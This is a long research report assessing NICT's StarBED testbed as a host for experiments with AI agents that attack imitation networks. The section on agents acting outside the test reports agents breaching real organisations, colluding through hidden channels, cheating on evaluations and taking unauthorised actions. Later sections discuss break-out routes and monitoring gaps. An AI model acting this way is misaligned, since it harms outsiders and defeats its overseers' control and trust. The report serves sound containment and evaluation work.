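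The groups installed before 2014 lasted eight to ten years, and the next three did not last as long. If groups W and X last as long as group P, NICT will have to replace them in 2028. If they last as long as the first servers, they will run until 2032, a year after the current plan ends. From April 2006 to July 2021, NICT had more than one generation in service and could retire one while others kept running. It now has only one, so the next replacement will affect every user at once.

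A sixth project would have been due in April 2026 under the five-year cycle, but NICT's history does not list one. A guide that NICT issued in May 2026 still calls the facility StarBED5.

### Joint research instead of rent

Any research institution or researcher from industry, universities or government may use StarBED for research, according to NICT's *Utilization Procedure*. They must first sign a contract with NICT, either for joint research or for research that NICT commissions from them. NICT publishes the detailed procedure only in Japanese, which is an obstacle for foreign teams.

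Joint research partners normally pay nothing for the servers, according to NICT's current guide to its facilities, but they do pay for any equipment and lines of their own. NICT's *委託研究または助成事業におけるBeyond 5G共用研究開発テストベッド利用についてのご案内* (2026) sets out a separate route for groups that already hold an NICT research commission or grant. These groups also use StarBED free of charge and should contact NICT at least a month and a half beforehand.

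The joint research contract makes NICT a partner in the project, though a limited one. According to its user guide, last revised in 2022, NICT normally works on improving testbed technology, and its participants usually come from the laboratory that runs the testbeds. A university studying AI attackers would therefore get help with the servers, but could not assume that NICT's malware analysts or exercise writers would take part.

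If the university wants 40 servers for October and November, it should approach NICT by the end of July, because NICT asks for two months' notice. It then submits a research plan, which NICT aims to review within ten working days, checking that the purpose is research and that the testbed can support it. After both sides sign the contract, the university still has to request its servers.

NICT allocates StarBED's servers in six rounds a year, each covering two months. Under the 2022 guide, requests for October and November are due by 15 September. NICT compares the requests, taking the type of contract into account, and may grant fewer servers than a team asked for. It allocates any remaining servers first come, first served. A team whose experiment runs into December must also apply in the next round, and might receive a different number of servers. Permission to use StarBED expires at the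 end of March, so a project that continues into April needs a new application.

A committee at NICT has to review any project that handles personal data, which takes about two months. A team that fills its imitation town hall with invented residents would avoid this review, but it would probably need the review if it also recorded how human defenders responded to the attacker.

Once the experiment starts, users can work remotely over an encrypted connection, for which NICT lends them an access token. NICT staff help on weekdays from 10:00 to 17:00. An AI agent can work all night, so the researchers would need their own people or automatic controls to stop it outside those hours.

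Users generally keep the rights to inventions they make alone. They must acknowledge StarBED in their papers, send NICT copies, tell it about press releases in advance and report their results every year. The general rules do not require users to publish details of an attack that others could repeat.

### Who is responsible for hostile code

Under the terms of use that NICT brought into force in April 2023, users may not break Japanese or foreign law, interfere with the testbed, use it purely for profit, or connect their own equipment without permission. They must also use it only for the purpose and in the way that NICT approved. The terms contain no specific rule on malware or other hostile code.

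The last of these rules is probably the most important for an intrusion experiment. A researcher can describe beforehand what a known worm will do on a closed network, but can't list every command an AI agent may run. The application would have to set limits instead, such as which machines the agent may reach and when the researchers will stop it. If the agent went beyond those limits, NICT could end the experiment even if the agent had harmed no outside system.

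Users are responsible for the content and behaviour of every program they load onto the testbed, and for any damage it does to NICT or anyone else. NICT does not guarantee the testbed's security. The terms make no exception for a program that escapes through a fault in NICT's equipment. However, they apply only to matters the research contract does not cover, so a team could negotiate a different division of responsibility before it starts.

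The team would also need to settle what happens to its data. NICT may use testbed data for research or to check or improve the service, within the limits the user has agreed to, and may share it with other users. Logs of a successful AI intrusion could contain a working attack method, so the researchers should exclude them from sharing or restrict access to them.

If the AI model runs outside StarBED, another clause requires users to follow the rules of any organisation whose service they reach through the testbed. A team that rents a model from an AI company would therefore need that company's permission for the attacks as well as NICT's. The team could avoid this by running the model on its own hardware, but it would then need NICT's consent to connect that hardware.

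These rules allow security research, and NICT has accepted malware experiments and contests on StarBED. But the rules place most of the risk on the user. A large company might accept that, but for a small university group the liability could outweigh the benefit of free use.

### How much the testbeds are used

According to NICT, 105 organisations used its testbeds for 208 projects or other uses in fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Of those uses, 23 were research that NICT had commissioned. The figures cover all of NICT's testbeds, including its mobile and long-distance networks, so StarBED's share can't be worked out from them.

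Use may have fallen. *テストベッド分科会 10年間の活動総括* (河口, 2026), a review by the chair of a committee that advised on the testbeds, reports more than 300 projects between 2016 and 2020. The two totals may count different things, though, and NICT changed what it offered between the periods. One large project can also occupy more servers than ten small ones. To judge whether StarBED is busy, we would need to know how many servers were in use and for how many days.

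NICT's history of StarBED lists five Hardening contests and nine practical sessions for the enPiT-Pro Security course between April 2021 and March 2026. These are the only outside uses it lists for those years. The list is selective and leaves out ordinary research, but it shows that NICT kept lending StarBED for security training while its testbed plans concentrated on mobile and optical networks.

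### The change of April 2026

NICT's *National Institute of Information and Communications Technology Launches Its 6th Mid- to Long-Term Plan* (2026) sets out the institute's work from April 2026 to March 2031. The plan has four strategic fields: AI and communication, Beyond 5G, quantum technology and cybersecurity. Beyond 5G is the government's name for the mobile and optical networks that will follow 5G.

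The plan also lists cybersecurity, including security technology that uses AI, as an area of basic research. The testbeds are under a different heading, "Testbed Construction Technologies for the Beyond 5G Era". NICT is bringing them together as the B5G Innovation Testbed, where companies and researchers can test everything from a network's equipment to the services that run over it.

Part of the pressure for this came from the ministry, whose advisory council called in 2025 for NICT to review what the testbeds offer, work more with outside organisations, and consolidate the facilities with cost-effectiveness in mind. The government also wants trials of optical networks and AI from 2028 and a full launch of the new networks around 2030. In slides from early 2026, NICT described preparing testbeds for that timetable as urgent.

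NICT described the older testbeds as places where researchers tried out their own technology. It intends the new one to let companies try technology that others have developed, so that more of it is put to use.

Two of the new testbed's four main functions come close to what AI intrusion researchers might want:

- **Large imitation networks:** NICT promises large, highly reproducible tests of network technology that does not yet exist in finished form. Its examples are disasters, smart homes, connected vehicles and networks that combine satellites with ground stations.
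- **Support for AI:** Users will be able to test technology that relies on AI, including large language models. The examples include automatic network control and applications built on digital copies of real places.

The other two functions add computing inside the network and connections to new technology from NICT and elsewhere. The examples for the first of these include "secure communication". None of the examples involves malware, an intruder or a test of how well an AI system can attack.

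This silence is weak evidence that NICT would refuse such work. The plan for 2021–2025 also centred the testbeds on Beyond 5G, yet the Hardening contests continued. NICT says the testbeds support its own research too, which could include work by its security laboratories. Competition for servers and staff is the more likely difficulty. In January 2026 NICT agreed with the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a public research funder, to give researchers in the agency's communications programme, CRONOS, a simpler application process and priority in allocating resources. A security team outside that programme could therefore have lower priority.

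NICT's plans for evaluating generative AI are separate from its plans for the testbeds. In February 2026, NICT presented its evaluation platform as AI research, with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet as partners. It listed cooperation on testbeds elsewhere, among its efforts to bring technology into use. To run an AI intrusion experiment, someone would have to bring together NICT's work on AI risks and its largest emulation facility, which have different partners.

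StarBED survived the change. NICT still listed it in September 2026, with training as one of its uses. CyReal, which is part of the new testbed, can run on StarBED's servers, which gives NICT a further reason to keep them. But neither the outline of the sixth plan nor the slides on the testbeds include a budget for StarBED, so we can't tell whether NICT has set money aside for the next generation of servers.

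Even a long-running testbed can be shut down, as JGN was. This long-distance research network was three years older than StarBED and had links to Seattle, Bangkok, Singapore and Hong Kong. NICT ended the international service on 26 December 2025, according to 河口, and the remaining domestic services by 31 March 2026. JGN is now the name of a community of people who develop and use network technology. StarBED's users can still connect over the Internet or through WIDE, but a partner abroad can no longer order a dedicated JGN link for an experiment that spans two countries.

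### CYNEX: sharing security work without lending servers

NICT also works with outsiders on security through the Cybersecurity Nexus (CYNEX). According to a press release from NICT, it set up CYNEX on 1 April 2021 as a meeting point for companies, universities and government. One CYNEX sub-project, Co-Nexus S, publishes security information, including an annual report on the attack traffic that NICT's sensors record. The sensors received about 701 billion packets in 2025.

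CYNEX also gives other organisations access to NICT's exercise material through an open platform called CYROP. This could save a college or training company much of the work of writing scenarios and building networks to run them on. In its report for fiscal 2025, NICT described CYNEX as central to its work on analysing threats, training people and developing defences that use AI.

CYNEX may be the better place to find NICT's security specialists and exercise material, but a team that needs to alter the machines and reset them between attacks would have to apply to use the StarBED testbed.

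## What AI intrusion experiments have needed from their test networks

A team has to work out what an AI intrusion experiment requires before it asks NICT for servers. StarBED's record is little help because the published trials took place elsewhere. The most informative trials come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models in cooperation with their developers.

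### The Last Ones: a company without defenders

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

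A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for two more models. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes industrial control equipment. The April version had got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. When steps depend on earlier ones, an early obstacle can prevent a test from measuring what an agent could do later.

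The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools. Agents started with initial access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

The results also depend on how long the agent may keep trying. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that testers should report performance across a range of token limits, because a low score may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. A testbed operator that had to reclaim its servers after a day would impose a similar limit.

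### Zero Energy: no planted route

AISI's builders put the weaknesses an attacker needed into the ranges of early 2026. They left no deliberate route through Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI described on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separately administered office, management and research networks. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on the machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agent started with a network connection but no login, and had to recover a credential for the research network's main administrator account without hints.

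GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 attempts, and an infrastructure fault stopped the other, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median attempt took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A range can evidently become too easy within months of completion, so a host has to be able to build new ones without much effort.

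Zero Energy was in some respects easier to attack than a well-run company's network. No security team watched it, and it had no real users. The builders switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

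Such an error is hard to catch on a range without a planted attack route, because the builders have no known attack to rehearse. Testers have to check which machines can reach which others, including when traffic carries a false sender address.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many working networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

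### What three successes in ten can show

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of finishing on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability of exactly three successes in ten attempts is then 120*p*³(1 − *p*)⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to choose the three successful attempts. This is 27% if *p* is 0.3, 13% if *p* is 0.15 and 12% if *p* is 0.5, so three successes would be an ordinary result for any of these agents.

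The 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from 7% to 65%. If *p* were 7%, three or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, three or fewer would occur about 2.5% of the time. The table gives intervals for the other results, calculated the same way.

| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
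| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The two versions of Mythos Preview together succeeded in nine of 20 attempts at The Last Ones. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The later version's higher score is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, but its success on Cooling Tower strengthens the case.

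For larger samples, the margin of error is roughly 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts. If the true rate is about 30%, a team needs 81 attempts to measure it to within ten percentage points and 323 to measure it to within five. The team needs about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 60%.

Tests need fewer attempts when the results are clear. Zero Energy distinguished the Astra models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol with about a dozen attempts by each Astra model, because the Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, leaving more attempts for uncertain cases.

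### When agents acted outside the test

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents they were testing had acted against real people or systems outside the test.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The evaluations dated back to April, so set-up errors can go unreported for months.

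OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation on 11–13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. When researchers removed one channel between the agents, the agents found another, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. A host running many copies of an experiment therefore has to isolate them from one another as well as from the Internet.

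The third case was AISI's own, and its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

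No agent had escaped. AISI had deliberately left Internet access on and asked for the developers' misuse filters to be turned off, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also acted this way in some correctly configured runs.

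Ten of 122 runs is 8%, but this is a poor estimate of the risk elsewhere, because the circumstances were unusual and the runs were not independent: most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity by Mythos 5. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour would be in other conditions, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had restricted Internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of the work. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests offline and monitored the agents separately to keep them within the test.

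### Eight requirements for a host

These trials point to eight things that a test network needs:

1. Identical resets. In a test that RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes, one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had left behind. In AISI's July incident, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. The calculation above assumes independent attempts, so each has to start with the same disks, accounts and passwords, and without leftovers anywhere the agent can reach.

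2. Many parallel copies. If every attempt took as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, 81 attempts would take 144 days one after another. With 27 copies of the network, they would take just over five days. At the median cost that Help Net Security gives for this model, $429 per success, the tokens would cost about $35,000.

3. Isolation that does not depend on the agent's good conduct. AISI had opened the Internet in July so that agents could download tools, and relied on them not to misuse it. On Zero Energy, the Astra models built or repaired tools themselves, and a host can also keep a stock of ordinary tools inside the sealed network, much as NICT's malware sandbox supplied imitation Internet services. One barrier may not be enough. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Irregular's *Assessing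 GPT-6 Astra*, so a host can't assume that fully updated isolation software has no flaw left to find.

4. A controlled path to the model. Zero Energy ran offline, but OpenAI's models normally run on remote servers, so AISI presumably kept one connection open for them. A program outside the imitation network can hold that connection, pass the model's commands in and send the results back, without giving any machine inside a route out. A team may also lose the developer's permission to use the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. Open models, which a team can run itself, avoid this risk, and AISI found that two recent ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks.

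5. Complete logs, with someone or something watching them live. AISI noticed its July incident through general security monitoring, days after the first unauthorised actions, and then had to review all 122 runs. Logs also show whether a success was genuine. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a final score alone cannot distinguish an intrusion from a shortcut. The logs have to be somewhere that the agent can't alter.

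6. Realistic users and defenders. The Last Ones had neither, and Zero Energy had only automatic protection. AISI had recognised the need for defensive tools early, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, and RAND also calls for tests with active defenders. Human defenders would have to work in shifts through a 42-hour attack, and they would learn from each attempt, so the next would no longer be identical. Teams could use automated defenders for the repeated runs and add people in a smaller number of separate ones.

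7. Unpublished scenarios. AISI moved from adapting public challenges to building its own ranges, mainly to make them more complex and realistic. Keeping the details private also prevents a model from finding the solution online or learning it in training. In the July incident, an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, so a scenario can leak even if its authors never publish it.

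8. Human baselines. AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, not a measurement. In its separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on more than a third, but had only a few timings for the six that take eight hours or more. To compare an agent with people, researchers would have to give several experts the same network, starting access and tools, and record how far each got as well as how long it took. If the experts also received the agent's exact instructions, they might notice a task that seemed impossible, like the misconfigured ones in July, before an agent went looking for a solution outside the test.

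## How far StarBED and NICT's tools meet those needs

StarBED has more than enough servers to imitate the networks that an AI agent would attack. It is much less well supplied with scenarios that an intruder could actually carry out, and nobody appears to have published a test of its isolation against a capable attacker. The table compares the eight requirements with what NICT and its partners have documented.

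| Requirement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identical resets | Met | Users can rewrite a node's whole disk between attempts |
| Many parallel copies | Met | Fifty copies of a 30-machine network need about 13 of some 250 nodes |
| Isolation | Partly met | StarBED has separate networks and a firewall, but no published break-out test |
| Controlled path to the model | Partly met | Users can link outside systems, but NICT lists no graphics processors in the nodes |
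| Complete logs, watched live | Unknown | The documented tools are old or belong to other NICT systems |
| Realistic users and defenders | Partly met | CYDER trainees could defend, but NICT has withdrawn its traffic generator |
| Unpublished scenarios | Not met | CYDER's scenarios are built for investigators, and thousands of people have seen them |
| Human baselines | Partly met | CYDER could supply people to defend, but hardly any to attack |

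### Resets and real equipment

An AI intrusion experiment could restore its disks between attempts the way the 2007 malware sandbox did, as long as the team also cleared any shared storage. NICT still lets users adjust the operating system, the virtual machines and the network for each experiment. It has published no timings for the current tools, so we don't know how long a reset takes.

StarBED can also run virtual machines directly on a physical server, so a team could probably keep the Windows credential protection that AISI had to switch off for Zero Energy. That would give the agent a more realistic target.

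Users can also attach their own devices to CyReal if the connectors fit. A team could add a real industrial controller to an imitation waterworks and test whether an agent that had learned about such equipment from manuals could operate it.

### Why servers are not the scarce part

Suppose a team wants to compare five models by running ten attempts per model, all at once. Each attempt needs its own range of 30 virtual machines with 4 GB of memory each.

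- 5 × 10 × 30 = 1,500 virtual machines
- 1,500 × 4 GB = 6,000 GB of memory
- 6,000 GB ÷ 512 GB per node = 11.7, or 12 nodes

This leaves out the memory each node needs for its own software. If that takes 32 GB, 480 GB remains per node, exactly enough for four ranges of 120 GB. Fifty ranges then need 13 nodes, or about 5% of StarBED.

Other limits can raise the number:

| What the team insists on | Nodes needed |
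|---|---|
| Enough memory, ignoring overhead | 12 |
| 32 GB reserved per node, no range split between nodes | 13 |
| One processor core per virtual machine | 27 |
| One range per node | 50 |
| A complete 40 GB disk for every virtual machine | 125 |

Only the last of these would take up half the testbed, and the team can avoid it by sharing disk images. If the 120 machines on a node share four 40 GB images, these take 160 GB of the node's 480 GB disk. That leaves about 2.7 GB per machine for changes, which is tight but workable if the team stores the logs elsewhere.

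Keeping each range on one node also suits CyRIS, JAIST's range builder, which appears unable to split a range between servers.

Ten attempts per model give only a rough estimate of its success rate. For a margin of error of ten percentage points, the team might need 81 attempts with each of the five models, or 405 in all. Thirteen nodes can hold 52 ranges at a time, so the team would need eight batches. If every attempt took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, all eight batches would take about two weeks, within one of NICT's two-month allocations.

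AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Next to that, borrowing 13 servers for two weeks is a small request.

### Keeping the agent in

An attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine might reach the node's management port. If four ranges share the node, the attacker could also interfere with the other three attempts. A team could reduce the risk by using some of StarBED's spare capacity to put each range on its own node. The attacker would still have a way towards the management network, so the team would also need to restrict the management port during the attack.

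NICT's *Contributions to Cyber Defence Trainings*, a sheet apparently from 2015, shows a more ambitious design. One part would monitor whether the environment was still isolated, and another would physically disconnect it if something went wrong. Other parts would capture traffic at any chosen point, analyse high-speed traffic in real time and store it for later study. It is unclear whether NICT built all of this or has kept any of it since replacing the servers. A team should ask about the disconnection mechanism, because an agent can keep running at weekends, when StarBED's staff are not working.

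The remote access and research-network links that NICT offers are convenient for a university several hundred kilometres away, but they make isolation harder. An agent could get out through a researcher's remote connection, especially if the researcher uses the same password inside and outside the range. During an attack, the team should close the links to research networks and allow remote access only to a monitoring machine that the agent can't reach.

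Before using a strong model, the team could ask human penetration testers to try to break out of an empty range, starting with administrator rights on one of its virtual machines. NICT would learn more about the range's isolation from this test than from any wiring diagram.

### Connecting the model

NICT's specification for the current nodes lists no graphics processors, which large language models normally need to run at a useful speed. A node has enough memory to hold many models, but reading from it is slow. At the memory speed NICT lists, a node's 16 memory modules could together deliver at most about 340 GB per second. A model that uses all of its 70 billion one-byte parameters for every token would have to read 70 GB to write one token. It could therefore write fewer than five tokens per second in a single conversation, and a million tokens would take more than two days.

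Models that use only part of their parameters for each token would be faster, but a large model would still have to run elsewhere, with a controlled link to the range. NICT probably has graphics processors at another site, since it has built its own Japanese language models. Alternatively, the team could attach processors of its own.

Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, is another possibility. Its AI Engine service runs several models on graphics processors in Japanese data centres and keeps data and communication within Japan, according to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026). One of the models, PLaMo 3.0 Prime from the AI company Preferred Networks, can work as an agent. Sakura already works with NICT on evaluating models, but their announced plans do not involve StarBED. The team would still need Sakura's permission for the attacks.

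The model can be linked to the range without a network connection. A gateway program outside the range could receive the model's next command and type it into the starting machine's console, as a person would at a keyboard, then copy the text on the screen and send it back to the model. The starting machine would have no network route to the gateway, so an intruder inside the range could not simply connect to the gateway. The gateway would still have to run on a well-protected machine and treat everything on the screen as untrusted.

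### Watching the attack

The gateway would record every command the model sent, but not what happened on the other 29 machines. The recorders NICT built for STARDUST and CYDERANGE would help capture that activity.

CYDERANGE and STARDUST belong to other parts of NICT, and a joint research contract for StarBED would not automatically include them. CYDERANGE's keystroke recorder would also run inside the machines under attack, where an intruder with administrator rights could switch it off or forge its records. STARDUST records at the virtual switch, which is safer as long as the attacker stays inside the virtual machine.

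Live monitoring also needs someone with the authority to stop a run. With 50 agents working at once for 42 hours, people could not read everything, so software would have to flag suspicious commands and pause the range until someone checked them. NICT has not documented such a system for StarBED.

### An office worth breaking into

CYDER would save experimenters some of the work of building a test environment, because NICT already has simulated town halls and ministries with more than 100 virtual machines. Its scenarios are less useful, because the attacks in them may exist only as planted evidence.

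The evidence that NICT plants for trainees could also spoil the test. If a CYDER log shows that an intruder used a contractor's account to reach the file server, the agent can read the log and try that account first. A success would then be a poor measure of its ability to find a route itself.

To turn a CYDER network into a target, builders would have to remove the planted traces, add real weaknesses and check that background machines respond properly when someone logs in or changes their settings.

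They would also need a new scenario, because a model's developer could have come across CYDER's existing ones even if they are not on the public Internet. Thousands of trainees have worked through those scenarios, and NICT has reused some of them for years. NICT also shares exercise material through its partnership CYNEX, which it says had 108 member organisations on 1 January 2026.

Ordinary user activity is another gap, since NICT has withdrawn its traffic generator, Xburner. A replacement is easy to find. *NetSecBed* (Bitzki, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a small testbed whose programs imitate ordinary clients, with a set frequency and interval between requests. But timed requests don't reproduce the behaviour of a clerk who opens an attachment, notices something odd and calls the IT office. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites research on programs that learn to imitate both normal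 and malicious behaviour, which might come closer.

NICT could test its own research on automated defence in a range. According to 高橋, in *AIとセキュリティの交差点*, NICT's security staff start with more than 800 million alerts and log entries a day, use rules to reduce these to about 100 suspicious alerts, then check those themselves and find about five serious ones. NICT wants AI to do part of this sorting. In a range, it could measure how often such a system noticed an AI intruder and how many false alarms it raised. A system trained on NICT's own alerts might do worse in an imitation town hall, where normal traffic looks different.

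### Baselines from CYDER trainees

CYDER's trainees could help researchers learn whether ordinary IT staff would find an AI agent's intrusion once it was over. The trainees already investigate attacks after the event, so they wouldn't have to work through the night while the agent was active. Researchers could let an agent attack a network, save the disks and logs, and give identical copies to many teams.

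An average CYDER session has about six full teams, so five sessions would provide 30. Researchers could have half the teams investigate an intrusion by an AI agent and the other half investigate one by a human expert on the same network. They would compare how long each team took to identify the first infected PC and how much of the attacker's route it reconstructed. Trainees would have to agree to take part, and NICT would have to review any use of their personal data.

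The result would be a baseline for municipal IT staff, many of them beginners, rather than for a professional security team. Such a baseline is still useful because many local authorities have nobody more specialised.

A baseline for attack is harder to get. Cyber Colosseo, NICT's Olympic training programme, taught some defenders to attack, but only for an afternoon, and it has ended. NICT's SecHack365 course has trained more than 300 young people since 2017, but it teaches them to develop security technology over a year rather than to attack. The researchers would probably have to hire penetration testers and pay each for several days. Twenty experts working 20 hours each would total 400 hours, which could easily cost more than the virtual machines.

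### What Japan tests now

There appears to be no published test of an AI agent attacking a network on StarBED or CYDERANGE. *RangeFactory* (2026), which covers building ranges that an attacker must cross in several hops, comes close to the subject but only cites two relevant tools: CyRIS, which its developers tested on StarBED, and PenGym, a training environment for programs that learn to attack by trial and error. NICT's own evaluations of AI concentrate on what models write.

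NICT founded its AI security centre, CREATE, in February 2025. The centre, which has offices in Tokyo and Washington, studies both the security of AI and the use of AI in security. NICT's brochure lists "AI-enabled cyberattacks and defence" among the centre's topics, so experiments with AI intruders would fit its remit. One CREATE project uses several AI agents to write and check the small programs that testers need to search software for hidden bugs. Another studies how attackers can evade an AI-based intrusion detector by altering their traffic without making the attack useless.

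NICT showed CREATE's AI Security Evaluation Platform at the trade fair Interop Tokyo in June 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *NICT、タチコマが育つ「WarpDrive」新機能やLLMの「AIセキュリティ評価基盤」などを展示* (2026). NICT describes it as a way to compare models on attack scenarios such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), harmful content and information leaks. The platform sends each model the same sets of prompts and assesses the answers.

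The centre's director, 高橋, explains in *AIセキュリティの評価基盤構築に向けて* that his team built the prototype by extending Purple Llama, an open toolkit for testing language models. The toolkit worked only with paid online services, so the team added support for models that run on local computers. The slides list 14 kinds of attack, such as hiding a forbidden request in code, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or asking in another language. 高橋 also notes that there was almost no public Japanese data on such attacks.

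Local models would also be useful for intrusion experiments, but these measure something different from jailbreak tests. A jailbreak test might show that a model will write a convincing phishing email if someone calls it fiction. It doesn't show whether the model could use the clerk's stolen password to reach a database, or what it would do if the password failed.

NICT's work also includes the "active evaluation platform", which has a similar name but a different design. It generates new borderline prompts automatically, because developers can train a model to do well on a fixed set. One component compares a model's answers with large numbers of web pages to find possible errors or bias, and the other produces risky prompts and judges the replies. On 14 October 2026, NICT, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet announced plans to put the platform into practical use. Mynavi News reported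 that Sakura aims to start operating it in the fiscal year beginning in April 2027. Replacing test questions before models can learn them would also suit intrusion scenarios, though checking a new network takes far more work than checking a new prompt.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI safety, has a similar emphasis. Since the start of fiscal 2026 it has led JAI-Trust, a project in which developers and researchers build shared tests for generative AI. About 60 people attended the first meeting in autumn 2025 (関根, 2026, in *JAI-Trust*). The project covers AI agents, but 大塚 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, defines security as protecting the AI system itself from deliberate attack. Tests of security in this sense treat the agent as the target rather than as the attacker, which is its role in an intrusion experiment.

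AISI Japan's guide to known attacks, *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026), has a similar scope. It covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or exploit its inputs and outputs. It treats stealing a model by breaking into the network through a faulty device as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. This limit is sensible for a guide to AI-specific attacks, but it means the guide doesn't cover intrusion by AI agents.

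Japan has some experience of wider tests. SherLOCK (2025), a Japanese AI security company, reported supporting two joint exercises for the international network of AI safety institutes, one on cybersecurity and one on agents. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド 別添* (2025) argues that routine checks with tools cannot fully establish whether a system's protections are adequate, and recommends testing from an attacker's point of view.

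A reasonable division of work would be for the institute to decide what to measure, CREATE to run the models and StarBED to provide the network. None of the three has announced such an arrangement.

### The case for hosting

NICT is a public body with no product to sell, so it could let models from competing companies attack the same network and report the results. This would be valuable because the quality of such studies depends heavily on the testbed, as *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) points out. The paper urges researchers to extend existing testbeds. If several groups used one network on StarBED, they could compare models directly, without differences in network difficulty affecting the results.

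NICT isn't entirely independent of AI developers, though. It works with Preferred Networks on language models, so it would have an interest in how those models perform. To address this, it could ask another institute to test them or check the logs.

NICT's experience with hostile code is a better reason to choose it. Researchers have run real malware on StarBED since at least 2007, and NICT's staff have watched human intruders explore imitation offices for weeks. However, much of this experience is in other laboratories, whose staff would not automatically join a StarBED project. The malware was also less adaptable than a modern AI agent, which can look for faults in the isolation.

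JAIST's open-source automation tools have already built large ranges on StarBED, so a team would not have to write a range builder from scratch. It would still have to update the tools for the current servers and for Windows, and design a difficult target itself.

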